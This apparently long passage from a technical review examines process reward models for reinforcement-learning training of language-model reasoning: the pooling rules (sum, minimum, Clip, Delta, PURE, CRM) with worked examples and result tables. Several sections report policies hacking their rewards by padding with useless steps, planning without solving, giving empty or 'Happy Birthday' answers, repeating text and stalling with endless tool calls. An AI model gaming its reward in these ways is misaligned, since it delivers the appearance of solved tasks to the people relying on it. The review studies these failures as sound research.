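A year later, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with the PRM's score for every step as a reward, plus 5 points for a correct answer. The model solved 24.9 percent of MATH before training and 30.6 percent after training with a reward for correct answers alone. With the step scores added, its accuracy dropped to 11.2 percent after one pass through the data, then fell further.

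The policy had learned to write many short, useless steps. One solution opens with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", and later steps are single words such as "ready" or "nothing". The solution's total reward was 146.42, so the 5 points for a correct answer hardly mattered.

The PRM scored the opening lines above 0.9 and the single words only 0.12 to 0.20. It correctly rated the worst steps as bad, but they still increased the total reward because any score above zero raises a sum.

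Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score r and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped reward = min(r − η, 0)

Suppose the steps for pens, books and the total in the school's bill score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and η is 0.9. The clipped rewards are then 0, −0.1 and 0. An extra step scoring 0.99 would add nothing to the sum, and one scoring 0.2 would lower it by 0.7, so adding steps can no longer raise it.

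Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. In a solution with K steps:

- reward for step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁, for every step before the second-to-last
- reward for step K − 1 = rₖ₋₁ with k = K, that is, the second-to-last step's own score
- reward for step K = 0, because the answer reward covers the last step

For the school's bill, the rewards are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, then 0.8, then 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the other terms cancel. For every step except the last, the process rewards from that step onward add up to its score. A policy therefore cannot increase the return for one step by writing more steps after it.

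Both corrections stopped the collapse. Accuracy on MATH reached 30.3 percent with Clip, 30.7 percent with Delta and 31.4 percent with both, compared with 30.6 percent for training on answer rewards alone. Across six models, adding the corrected step scores to answer rewards changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points, so the PRM contributed little even after correction.

Simpler remedies were less reliable. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution and checked whether its reward rose. When they subtracted a penalty for each step, the padded version still scored higher in all three tests. Using the mean step score instead of the sum failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times. This failure follows from Shihab and colleagues' padding theorem whenever the repeated sentence scores above the solution's average step score.

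A mean can also reward a policy for splitting steps, as it did in *ScalePRM*. If three of four steps are correct, the share of correct steps is 0.75. Splitting each correct step into three raises the share to 0.9, although the solution contains the same error.

### From the sum to the minimum

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is its return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

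Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of distant rewards. Cheng and colleagues set it to 1 in their analysis, so every later step counts in full. If step rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return of a ten-step solution can be from −10 to 10, and this range grows with every added step.

PURE replaces the sum with the minimum. If w is the position of the lowest-scoring step, the return is:

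Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

When training on the minimum, all steps up to and including the worst one get the worst score, since they led the policy to it. Later steps get nothing, because they don't affect the minimum.

Existing training code adds rewards up, so Cheng and colleagues transform the rewards first and leave the code as it is:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

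The fraction is a softmax, so the step weights are positive and add up to 1. The minus sign gives lower scores more weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight and the sum of the transformed rewards approaches the minimum score. The main experiments used T = 0.1.

Suppose a solution has step rewards of 1, 1 and −1. The table compares it with four variations.

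| Solution | Step rewards | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a wrong last step | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Last step dropped | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Last step corrected | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrected, plus three restatements | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| First step only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dropping the incorrect last step raises the sum from 1 to 2 and the minimum from −1 to 1, so both rules can reward a policy for stopping early. The sum gives more for finishing correctly than for stopping. If the last step is right with probability p, attempting it gives an expected sum of 1 + 2p, which is higher than the 2 for stopping when p is above one half. The expected minimum is 2p − 1, which is lower than the 1 for stopping unless success is certain. The minimum removes the reward for restatements, but makes stopping early more attractive than the sum does.

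The two rules also distribute credit differently. In the original solution, the summed returns for the three steps are 1, 0 and −1, so training encourages the first step and discourages the attempt at an answer. With the minimum, all three steps get −1.

Cheng and colleagues show this with a solution from their own training run, to a problem about rotating a complex number. The policy wrote three planning steps and six working steps, and some of the working steps were wrong. The summed returns were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for all six working steps. Even the first working step, which scored 0.90, had a return of −0.17 because of the errors that followed. Training on these returns would teach the policy to write planning steps instead of solving the problem. With the transform, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest return.

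That illustration uses T = 1, which only roughly approximates the minimum. The transformed rewards add up to about −0.14, although the lowest score is −0.70. At T = 0.1, the sum for the same scores would be about −0.66.

### Results on three base models

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems. "Both" means the Qwen model received PRM scores on every problem and a reward for correct answers on a tenth of them.

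| Policy | Before training | PRM only, minimum | Checked answers only | Both, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When trained on the sum of step scores, the policy collapsed at update 25, with or without the checked answers. By update 80 its average accuracy had fallen to about 30 percent, below the untrained model's 39.5 percent. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates with the same critic and the same kind of policy. On MATH-500, runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30 percent as many updates.

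This comparison is the best evidence that the pooling rule can cause a collapse by itself. But it also changes the size of the rewards, because a sum over many steps can be many times larger than any single score. Training on the mean would have kept the rewards in the same range as the minimum, but the paper does not report such a run.

The 53.3 percent average overstates the combined method's advantage, because most of its lead comes from AMC 2023, a small test on which it scored 82.5 percent and the other two methods each scored 60. On the remaining four tests, the combined method averaged 46.0 percent, compared with 45.3 for checked answers and 45.4 for the PRM alone. The paper also reports only each run's best saved checkpoint, so the scores don't show any later decline.

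### Three kinds of hacking and a sudden collapse

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the PRM.

The first was to plan without solving, which summing the step scores encouraged. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" but never calculated anything.

The second was to put the whole solution into one step. The cause was the baseline, an average over other solutions to the same problem that training subtracts from each return. An early version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step, which penalised solutions with many steps. If the lowest score is 0.8 and the baseline is 0.2 per step, a one-step solution keeps 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a four-step solution keeps 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The policy learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps,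 so the critic had only one block of text to score. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token.

The third was to write nothing useful. Policies answered "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty, much as Tiwari and colleagues' policy stopped after one sentence. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a step cannot depend on whether anything follows. Every run that used only the PRM and the minimum ended in this behavior, which began at update 270 in the run that the paper plots.

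The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits PURE's use of the minimum step score with suppressing reward hacking and preventing policies from "thinking" without solving the problem. The second claim fits the evidence, but the first is too strong, because using the minimum only delayed the empty answers.

Training with checked answers caused a different problem. One such run, which also doubled the PRM's rewards, collapsed at update 365. From update 361, the checker had been rewarding long, highly repetitive solutions because they ended in the right answer, and the policy quickly learned to repeat itself.

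Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the answer reward from solutions with long stretches of repeated text. This helped little, because the policy switched to near-synonyms that their repetition measure could not detect. Training on the minimum does not discourage repetition either, since a repeated step that scores well leaves the minimum unchanged. The PRM could in principle have given the repetition a lower score, but its training data did not include such patterns.

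### The same rule with different critics

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a team at EPFL reran PURE's code with two critics trained from the same base model on the same solutions. One learned from human step labels, and the other, uPRM, learned from a language model's estimates of where each solution first went wrong. Both runs pooled the step scores by taking the minimum, so any difference between the runs comes from the scores themselves.

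With the critic trained on human labels, all three policies eventually wrote empty or very short responses, which earned a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. With uPRM, both mathematics models finished training without any sign of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B exploited uPRM, but only after about 100 updates, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3 for n, it set out the two possible cases but did not solve them, and received a reward of 0.99.

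The team then trained a third critic with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels produced by uPRM. With this critic, the policy no longer gave empty answers but wrote complete solutions as a single long step, even though the code already included Cheng and colleagues' correction for single-step solutions. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method.

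Training on the minimum step score favors stopping early because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The step scores determine where stopping gives the policy a higher reward. If a critic scores an empty response at 0.65, that response gets a higher reward than any solution with a step below 0.65. If the critic scored empty responses at zero, the policy would have to write something at least plausible to do better.

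Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not reliably help. Policies still exploited the critic trained on human labels, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so sooner with the checked answers than without them. This conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' results, where checked answers for the same proportion of problems kept training stable.

The example with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 shows why 10 percent may be too little. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward for the last step. If every problem has a checked answer, attempting the step is worth 2p − 1 + p on average, which beats stopping, worth 1, when p is above two thirds. If only a tenth of the problems have checked answers and the policy cannot tell which, the average is 2p − 1 + 0.1p, which beats stopping only when p is above 95 percent. Real scores are less extreme, so the threshold will vary with the critic and with how often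 the policy is right.

### Agents that kept gathering evidence

A similar failure can occur without a sum or a minimum. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent inspected footage with software tools, then had to select shots, order them, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1, and the turn's score was the average.

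Every turn received a shared term for the quality of the finished edit, plus a term for its own score:

credit for turn t = outcome term + λ × (score of turn t − mean score at turn t) / standard deviation at turn t

The mean and standard deviation come from other attempts at the same task. The formula does not include the scores of later turns. λ stayed at 0.5 in one run, and in another it fell from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30, leaving only the outcome reward. The table shows results on films held out of training.

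| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process reward throughout | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process reward phased out | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

When the process reward was used throughout training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of turns before delivering an edit. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the process reward preserved much of the careful inspection and cut the share of unfinished attempts from 44.1 to 6.2 percent.

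Adding up scores cannot be the cause, because each turn was credited only with its own score. The scoring rules are a more likely cause. A turn could earn +1 by producing new, relevant information, and an agent can nearly always find another frame to look at. The formula also compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other attempts. An agent that finishes at turn 40 is therefore missing from the comparison at turn 80, so the process term never reflects that finishing was better than continuing.

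The process reward still helped on the longest task, finishing the sound and transitions, which took the untrained agent 87 turns on average. The score on this task was 0.201 with the outcome reward alone, 0.239 with the process reward throughout, and 0.293 when Zhao and colleagues phased the process reward out. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

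### Step order in the trained policies

None of these studies measured whether training changed the order of reasoning steps. Pan and colleagues report only the accuracy of final answers. Gao and colleagues also tracked the length and number of steps of solutions, Cheng and colleagues added a measure of repetition, and the EPFL team measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point. In one task, Zhao and colleagues scored the order of the shots in the trailer, but not the order of the agent's own steps. In any of these experiments, a policy could have started to state results before deriving them, and the published measurements would not have shown it.

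The arithmetic suggests that training on the minimum should discourage misordered steps better than training on the sum, provided that the critic gives a misplaced step a lower score. In the earlier example of the school's bill, the score of the step that states the total falls from 0.95 to 0.3 when that step is moved to the start. The sum falls from 2.65 to 2.0, but adding one restatement that scores 0.9 raises it to 2.9, above the original. The minimum falls to 0.3, and no added step can raise it.

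Neither rule helps if the critic gives the total the same score in both positions. In that case the step scores themselves have to change, which is the aim of training with conditional scores.

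## Conditional reward modeling: making each score depend on earlier steps

Several groups have changed how critics learn step scores to try to capture dependencies between steps. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, trained a critic by ranking the steps of a solution against one another. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a critic to estimate the probability that a step keeps the solution correct, given that all earlier steps kept it correct. They call this conditional reward modeling (CRM).

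Both critics were better at choosing answers than an ordinary PRM in most tests, and a policy trained on CRM's scores alone did at least as well as one trained on checked answers. But both methods tie their scores to reaching the right answer, so even a perfect version could accept a solution that states a total before its parts.

### What the ranking loss ties together

Li and Li object that most PRMs learn by classification, which treats the steps of a solution as independent. The usual loss for a solution of n steps is:

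loss = −(1/n) × Σ [cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here cᵢ is 1 if step i is correct and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the critic's score. The critic's input includes the whole prefix, so pᵢ can depend on every earlier step. But each term in the loss uses only one step's score, so the term for step 1 stays the same whatever score step 2 gets. The objection is therefore fair about the loss, but not about the critic's input.

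In Li and Li's method, a step's score Q is the log-odds of reaching the right answer after that step. They prove that Q should rise with each correct step and fall with each wrong one, assuming that success is likelier from a correct state than from a wrong one. Their loss for the t-th correct step is:

loss(t) = −log { exp(Qₜ) / [Σ exp(Q) over correct steps up to t + Σ exp(Q + ζ) over wrong steps] }

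The first sum includes the starting point, where Q is fixed at 0. The margin ζ forces a wide gap between correct and wrong steps.

Suppose a three-step solution has an error at step two, so the third step also counts as wrong. The first step has Q = 1, and ζ is 2. If both wrong steps have Q = −1, the first step's loss is 1.21. If they have Q = −4, its loss is 0.38, although its own score is the same. The new dependency is between the scores, and the formula does not account for whether one step uses another's result. It ranks correct steps by position, so whichever of the pens and books steps comes second should get the higher score.

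Li and Li trained ranking and classification critics on Math-Shepherd's data and scored each solution by its lowest step score. The ranking critic picked a correct solution for 51.4 percent of MATH-500 problems and the classifier for 39.8 percent when choosing from 128 solutions per problem by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. This is the paper's headline result and its largest gap. With eight solutions, the figures were 47.6 and 43.6 percent. With 128 solutions from a weaker model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the better of two ranking critics reached 44.6 percent and the classifier 42.0 percent.

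Much of the benefit seems to come from the margin. On the MetaMath solutions, removing it lowered accuracy from 44.6 to 36.4 percent. Ranking the wrong steps among themselves, in line with the theory, lowered accuracy to 40.2 percent, probably because every step after the first error is automatically marked wrong in the training data.

### From conditional probabilities to a reward

CRM starts from the first step at which a solution enters a "wrong state", meaning that it can no longer reach the right answer. Call the position of that step z. The critic predicts h(t), the probability that step t is where the solution goes wrong, given that no earlier step was:

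h(t) = P(z = t | z ≥ t)

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the solution is still on track after step t is:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

CRM assumes that the answer is wrong exactly when the solution has entered a wrong state. For a solution with T steps, S(T) is therefore the probability of a right answer. The probability that the solution first goes wrong at step z is:

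p(z) = h(z) × S(z − 1)

The training loss has one term for solutions with right answers and two for solutions with wrong ones:

- right answer: L_S = −log S(T)
- wrong answer: L_W + L_z = −log(1 − S(T)) − log p(z)

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is the change it makes to log S:

r(t) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

These rewards add up to log S(T), so maximising their sum means maximising the critic's estimate that the answer is right.

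Suppose step two of the solution to the school's bill contains the error 2 × 5 = 12, which makes the total 24. The values of h below are invented.

| Step | h(t) | S(t) | p(t) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens cost 12 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | −0.105 |
| Books cost 12 (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.270 | 0.630 | −1.204 |
| Total is 24 | 0.2 | 0.216 | 0.054 | −0.223 |

L_W is −log(1 − 0.216) = 0.243 and L_z is −log 0.630 = 0.462, so the loss is 0.705. The rewards add up to log 0.216 = −1.532, and the faulty step accounts for most of that.

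Now suppose the critic instead assigns the highest h to the step about the pens, with values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three steps. S(3) is still 0.216 and L_W is still 0.243, but L_z rises to −log(0.3 × 0.1) = 3.51, so only L_z trains the critic to locate the error.

L_z is less new than the paper suggests. It equals −log h(z) minus the sum of log(1 − h(t)) over the earlier steps, which, apart from averaging, is the ordinary classification loss for every step through the first error. L_S is likewise the ordinary loss for a solution whose steps are all correct. Lightman and colleagues also used labels that stop at the first error and multiplied the resulting scores, so Zhang, Shan and colleagues are wrong to say that such critics assess each step in isolation. The new term is L_W, which can never exceed L_z because p(z) is one of the probabilities that add up to 1 − S(T).

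When Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed L_z, accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions to MATH-500 problems fell from 56.6 to 38.2 percent, below the 44.8 percent for majority voting. Using L_z on a tenth of the eligible data raised accuracy to 47.6 percent. They did not remove L_W, so its contribution is unknown.

### Choosing answers and guiding a search

For a fair comparison, Zhang, Shan and colleagues retrained the competing critics on the same base models and the same Math-Shepherd data. They tested best-of-N selection and beam search, which scores unfinished solutions, keeps the best few and generates several continuations of each. The table gives accuracy in percent. The best-of-N critics use a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the beam-search critics use Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a budget of 100 samples. Gaokao2023 contains questions from China's university entrance exam.

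| Critic | Best of 8, MATH-500 | Best of 128, MATH-500 | Beam search, MATH-500 | Beam search, Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome critic | 51.6 | 49.2 | 60.7 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 54.2 | 54.6 | 60.1 | 43.8 |
| Q-value ranking | 53.2 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 43.3 |
| CRM | 53.0 | 56.6 | 64.1 | 48.4 |

CRM's advantage in choosing among finished solutions is small. With 128 candidates it beats the ranking critic by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, and with eight candidates it comes third. The pooling rule also differs in this comparison, because CRM multiplies its step probabilities while the other process critics take the minimum.

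The beam-search results are stronger. They are averages over three random seeds, although each figure comes from the best of several beam widths. Beam search has to compare unfinished solutions that took different routes, and S(t) is meant to have the same meaning in all of them. But CRM's lead depends on the base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, CRM scored 41.0 percent on MATH-500, slightly below the ranking critic's 41.3 percent.

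Zhang, Shan and colleagues argue that ranking scores are hard to compare across solutions, because adding a constant to every score in a solution leaves their order unchanged. This does not fully apply to Li and Li's practical loss, which fixes the starting score at 0. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested comparability by pooling the solutions to all questions and measuring how well each critic's scores ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.850 for CRM and 0.799 for the ranking critic, but the ordinary PRM nearly matched CRM at 0.845.

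### Training with and without checked answers

In the reinforcement learning experiments, every policy started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on about 57,000 problems. The table gives percent accuracy on two tests and the average over all six tests the paper reports.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| Q-value ranking | 72.0 | 13.3 | 36.6 |
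| PURE (minimum step score) | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Checked answers | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| PURE and checked answers | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| CRM and checked answers | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

Much of CRM's 4.9-point lead over training on checked answers comes from small tests. On AIME 2024, the CRM policy solved 13 of the 30 problems and the policy trained on checked answers solved nine. Adding checked answers to CRM lowered the count to ten, probably by chance. On the three larger tests, CRM averaged 52.4 percent and training on checked answers averaged 50.9 percent. These results suggest that CRM matched training on checked answers in this experiment. No other critic in the table did so as convincingly without using checked answers.

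With the ordinary PRM and the ranking critic, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell. The policies wrote long, repetitive responses. In one example, a policy starts a sound solution to an arithmetic sequence problem, then repeats "Sum of the first 9 terms" and finally writes "Let" over and over. Zhang, Shan and colleagues measured repetition as the share of two- or three-word sequences that had already appeared. This share came close to its maximum under both critics but stayed low with CRM.

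They also counted expressions such as "wait", "recheck" and "however" per 1,000 tokens as a measure of self-reflection. The count rose steadily with CRM, along with accuracy. This measure is crude because a policy can write "however" without checking anything.

CRM's rewards are never positive, so repeating a step cannot raise their sum. To test whether this alone explains the stability, the researchers took logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores, which makes them negative too. The responses then became very short, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4 percent. This is probably because an ordinary PRM's score covers the whole prefix, so adding the logarithms penalizes the policy for the same risk at every step. With conditional probabilities, a sound step after a sound prefix adds almost no penalty.

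Another variant kept CRM's probabilities but used 1 − h(t) as the reward instead of its logarithm. According to the paper, responses became short too, which is puzzling because positive rewards should favour extra steps. The variant's scores are also identical to those of the logarithmic PRM on four of the six tests, an odd coincidence for two separately trained policies. The ablation needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

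As with PURE's minimum, another step can lower CRM's total reward but never raise it, so the incentive to stop early remains. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from a reward-shaping theorem, which proves that certain added rewards do not change which policy is best under the original reward. The theorem gives no guarantee for a run without checked answers, because such a run has no original reward to preserve. They saw no collapse into empty answers, but PURE had also been stable for more than 200 updates before it collapsed.

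### Three alternatives from 2026

Other critics learn from whole-response labels and try to work backwards to meaningful scores for each prefix. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from the reward models that developers train on human preferences. These learn which of two responses is better from the score at the last token, and their scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties for a response with K tokens:

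lookahead penalty = Σ (rₖ − r_K)²

smoothness penalty = Σ (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)²

The first pulls each token's score towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the next token's score. Training holds those targets fixed, so earlier scores move towards later ones. The best possible score for a prefix is then the expected final score given that prefix.

The penalties made scoring of unfinished responses much more accurate. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model saw only the first half of each response, it picked the better one 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent without the penalties. Its accuracy on full responses hardly changed. A version trained on mathematics reached an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for the best competing method trained on the same kind of data. F1 here balances finding the first error against accepting correct solutions.

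One example shows the critic using earlier text. A response listing the Fibonacci numbers has 10 instead of 8 after 3 and 5, and the score drops sharply at the token 10, which is wrong only because of the numbers before it.

LCA, the method of Jia and colleagues, learns the probability that each prefix contains an error, using only final answers. It relies on multiple-instance learning, which trains on labelled groups whose members have no labels. Here each solution is a group and its prefixes are the members. A solution is wrong if any prefix contains an error, so the obvious way to pool the prefixes' error probabilities is to take the maximum.

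In a preliminary experiment, that rule failed. The critic gave a meaningful score only to the last prefix and a trivial value to all the others. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the critic could fit the labels without learning anything about earlier steps. Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

error score = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σ exp(pⱼ/α)

If the error probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and α is 1, the score is 0.71. The later prefixes count for more, but the first still affects the result, so training has to give it a sensible value. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, LCA scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for Q-value ranking, though Q-value ranking did better on the two hardest of the four sets.

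SPRM, from Bao and colleagues, is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which gives each player their average contribution over every order in which the players could join. SPRM uses only the order in which the policy wrote the steps, so the Shapley value reduces to the difference a step makes when it is added to the prefix before it.

That assumption is too strict for the school's bill. Suppose the chance of success is 0.2 at the start, 0.4 with only the pens step, 0.5 with only the books step and 0.9 with both. If the pens step comes first, it gets a credit of 0.2 and the books step gets 0.5. Averaging over both valid orders would give the pens step 0.3 and the books step 0.4.

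Small errors in the estimates can reverse the signs of these differences, so SPRM does not use them directly. It starts with a blank input to the small network that predicts success, gradually changes it into the representations of all the steps, and adds up each step's effect on the prediction. In an ablation, labels from this procedure gave an F1 of 50.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 35.5 for labels from prefix differences. Adding a consistency check and a second score, based on how often solutions with similar steps succeed, raised the F1 to 60.0.

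With the same base model and 20,000 training solutions, SPRM scored 58.5, compared with 57.0 for labels from a language-model judge and 34.9 for Monte Carlo labels. In reinforcement learning, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy solved 70.0 percent of MATH-500 when trained with SPRM and checked answers, and 65.2 percent with checked answers alone, averaged over three training runs.

### Do the scores depend on step order?

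All five critics read the prefix, so any of them could change a step's score when the step moves, but this doesn't prove that they use step order. Neither Zhang, Shan and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues move any steps in their experiments. The main experiments on Q-value ranking and LCA measure answer selection and error location, and Nikulkov's tests of intermediate scores keep each response in its original order.

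Success on those tests is weak evidence that a critic tracks dependencies between steps, because it can locate an error like 2 × 5 = 12 without reading any other step. Conditional probabilities alone also don't make a critic sensitive to order, as the pens-and-books chain showed.

An experiment on SPRM comes closest to testing whether step order matters. Bao and colleagues compared several networks that predict success from the step representations. The best network reads the representations in order, both forwards and backwards, and the second best averages them, which discards their order. The averaging network's result doesn't show that order is irrelevant, because the language model had already read the earlier steps when it produced each representation.

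CRM would be easy to test because h has a clear meaning. If the critic checks that a step follows from the earlier ones, h for the step that totals the school's bill should be high when that step comes first and low when it comes after the steps for pens and books.

However, CRM's definition of a wrong state does not require this. A solution that opens with the correct total can still reach the right answer, so it has not entered a wrong state. A perfectly trained critic should therefore give that step an h close to 0. CRM's Monte Carlo training labels have the same effect. Q-value ranking, SPRM and the mathematical version of Nikulkov's critic also target the chance of success.

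LCA's definition of an error includes a conclusion that doesn't follow from the preceding steps. But its training labels depend only on the final answer, so a scrambled solution with the right answer would teach the critic that every prefix is free of errors. The training signal would have to distinguish a broken order from a sound one for any of these methods to penalise the broken order reliably.

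## CRoS: rewarding chains whose order matters

*CRoS*, a paper from October 2026, uses step order as a training signal. The method scrambles the lines of each correct solution and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the final answer. Solutions with the largest drops earn a bonus. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 46.8 percent of the problems in five unseen puzzle datasets, compared with 41.8 percent after training on answers alone. The lead shrank in a larger test.

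The bonus goes to chains whose order helps a model find the answer, which is related to having a valid order but different from it.

### Comparing a chain with scrambled copies

The method scores each chain with a frozen copy of the policy, saved before training. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that this copy assigns to the policy's final answer, given the question and a chain. The score is:

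F = ℓ(original chain) − average ℓ(scrambled chains)

CRoS draws two random scrambles of each chain, normally accepting only those whose Kendall correlation with the original is at most 0.3. It skips chains with fewer than four lines, so the school's bill example needs a fourth: "Paying with 30 leaves 30 − 22 = 8 in change." Suppose the frozen model assigns the answer, 8, a probability of 0.9 after the original chain, 0.6 after the first scramble and 0.3 after the second. With natural logarithms, F is −0.105 − (−0.511 − 1.204)/2 = 0.75.

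The size of F also depends on how confident the frozen model is about a question, so CRoS converts the scores into ranks. It compares only the correct solutions to the same question, and the lowest F has rank 1:

bonus = 0.3 × [2 × (rank − 1) / (number of correct solutions − 1) − 1]

A correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns 0.2. The table shows four correct solutions with invented scores.

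| Solution | F | Rank | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.40 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| D | −0.05 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, and every correct solution earns more. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.3, solution D would also earn 0.2, the same as that wrong answer. This may be why the lower weight worked better. Average accuracy across five difficulty levels was 41.3 percent with a weight of 0.3 and 39.8 percent with a weight of 1. Using the raw scores at a weight of 1 gave 34.5 percent, below the 38.0 percent from training on answers alone.

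However, ranking ignores how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.011, 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008 would receive the same four bonuses as those in the table, even though two random scrambles could easily reverse their order by chance.

The score handles misplaced results better than the information-gain rewards do. F averages zero over every possible order of the same lines, because scrambling an already scrambled chain makes it no worse on average. An order earns a positive score only if it makes the answer more likely than its scrambles do. When a solution opens with its answer, the scrambles may well make that answer more likely, and F would then be negative. This advantage depends on the frozen model responding to order.

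### Why deleting steps is a poor substitute

Earlier rewards with a similar aim change the content of the chain. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, proposed two of them. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) cuts off a chain of T tokens after each token k, then compares the model's probability of its own answer at that point, pₖ, with the probability after the full chain:

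CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability of the school's total is 0.2 after the pens step, 0.5 after the books step and 0.99 after the total. CIR, measured once per step, is about 0.20. If the total comes first and the probability stays at 0.99, CIR is 0. CIR therefore discourages a policy from stating its answer early, but a policy can also raise CIR by withholding the answer until the end, whether or not the earlier steps support that answer.

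Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the chain alone. After a program removes the answer from the chain, GPT-4o-mini follows the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they differ. A chain with its steps out of order can still score 1, as long as GPT-4o-mini can piece them together.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on answer rewards for 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles with automatic checkers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

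*CRoS* objects to deleting steps because deletion confounds order with content. Removing the line "12 + 10 = 22" interrupts the argument but also removes the number 22, and either change could lower the answer's probability. Two older measures have similar problems. Early Answering deletes the later steps and checks whether the answer changes, while Adding Mistakes inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.

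Policies exploited these measures when they became rewards. A policy can make its answer unstable by never properly working it out. With Early Answering and CIR, chains shrank to averages of 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for answer rewards alone and 1,762 for CRoS. Only 27 and 30 percent of these chains explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74 percent for CRoS. Adding Mistakes gave policies an incentive to leave errors uncorrected. The share of chains containing self-correction fell to 12 percent, from 18 percent with answer rewards. In Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number, the share of steps that tried a calculation fell from 80 to 31 percent, while CRoS kept it at 74 percent.

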